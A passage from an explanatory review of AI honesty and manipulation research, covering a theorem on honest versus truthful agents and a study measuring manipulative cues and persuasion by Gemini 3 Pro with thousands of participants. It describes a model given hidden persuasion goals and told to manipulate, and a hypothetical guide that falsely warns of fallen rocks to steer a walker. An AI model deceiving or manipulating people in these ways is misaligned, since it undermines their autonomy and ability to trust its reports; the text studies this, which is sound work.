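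They also prove that honest and truthful policies coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Like the theorem about predictable mistakes, this result assumes that the agent's answer affects its utility only through how the answer is marked. That assumption holds for a guide that wants good marks from the rangers, but not for one that shares the walker's utility function, because its report also changes where she walks. Such a guide can have a reason to report fallen rocks even when it knows there are none.

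### Measuring manipulation in conversations

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards. They then rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

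The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The cards also gave every participant one-sided information.

To measure the process, a second language model searched the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other. To measure outcomes, the researchers compared both versions with the cards:

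| Outcome | Public policy | Investments | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing opinion | Both versions more often | Both more often, especially when told to manipulate | Less often when not told to manipulate |
| Changed sides | Both more often | Both more often | More often only when told to manipulate |
| Agreed to a further step, such as signing a petition | Both more often | No clear difference | No clear difference |
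| Committed money | No clear difference | Both more often | No clear difference |

In public policy, the version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often but was no more effective. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's opinions, while those that maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a finding from one country may not hold in another.

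In practice, Akbulut and colleagues separate persuasion from manipulation by the wording of messages. This makes manipulation measurable without a causal model of anyone's reasoning, but using a cue isn't the same as bypassing someone's reasoning. A warning about real rocks might count as an appeal to fear, while none of the eight cues covers omitting the other side of the argument, which the cards did by design. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of opinion may come from good arguments, manipulation or both.

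The experiment also gave the model a goal of its own, so the model is more like an adviser with something to sell than like the walker's guide. The guide's false warning could be calm and polite and contain none of the cues. An evaluator would have to know that no rocks had fallen to catch it.
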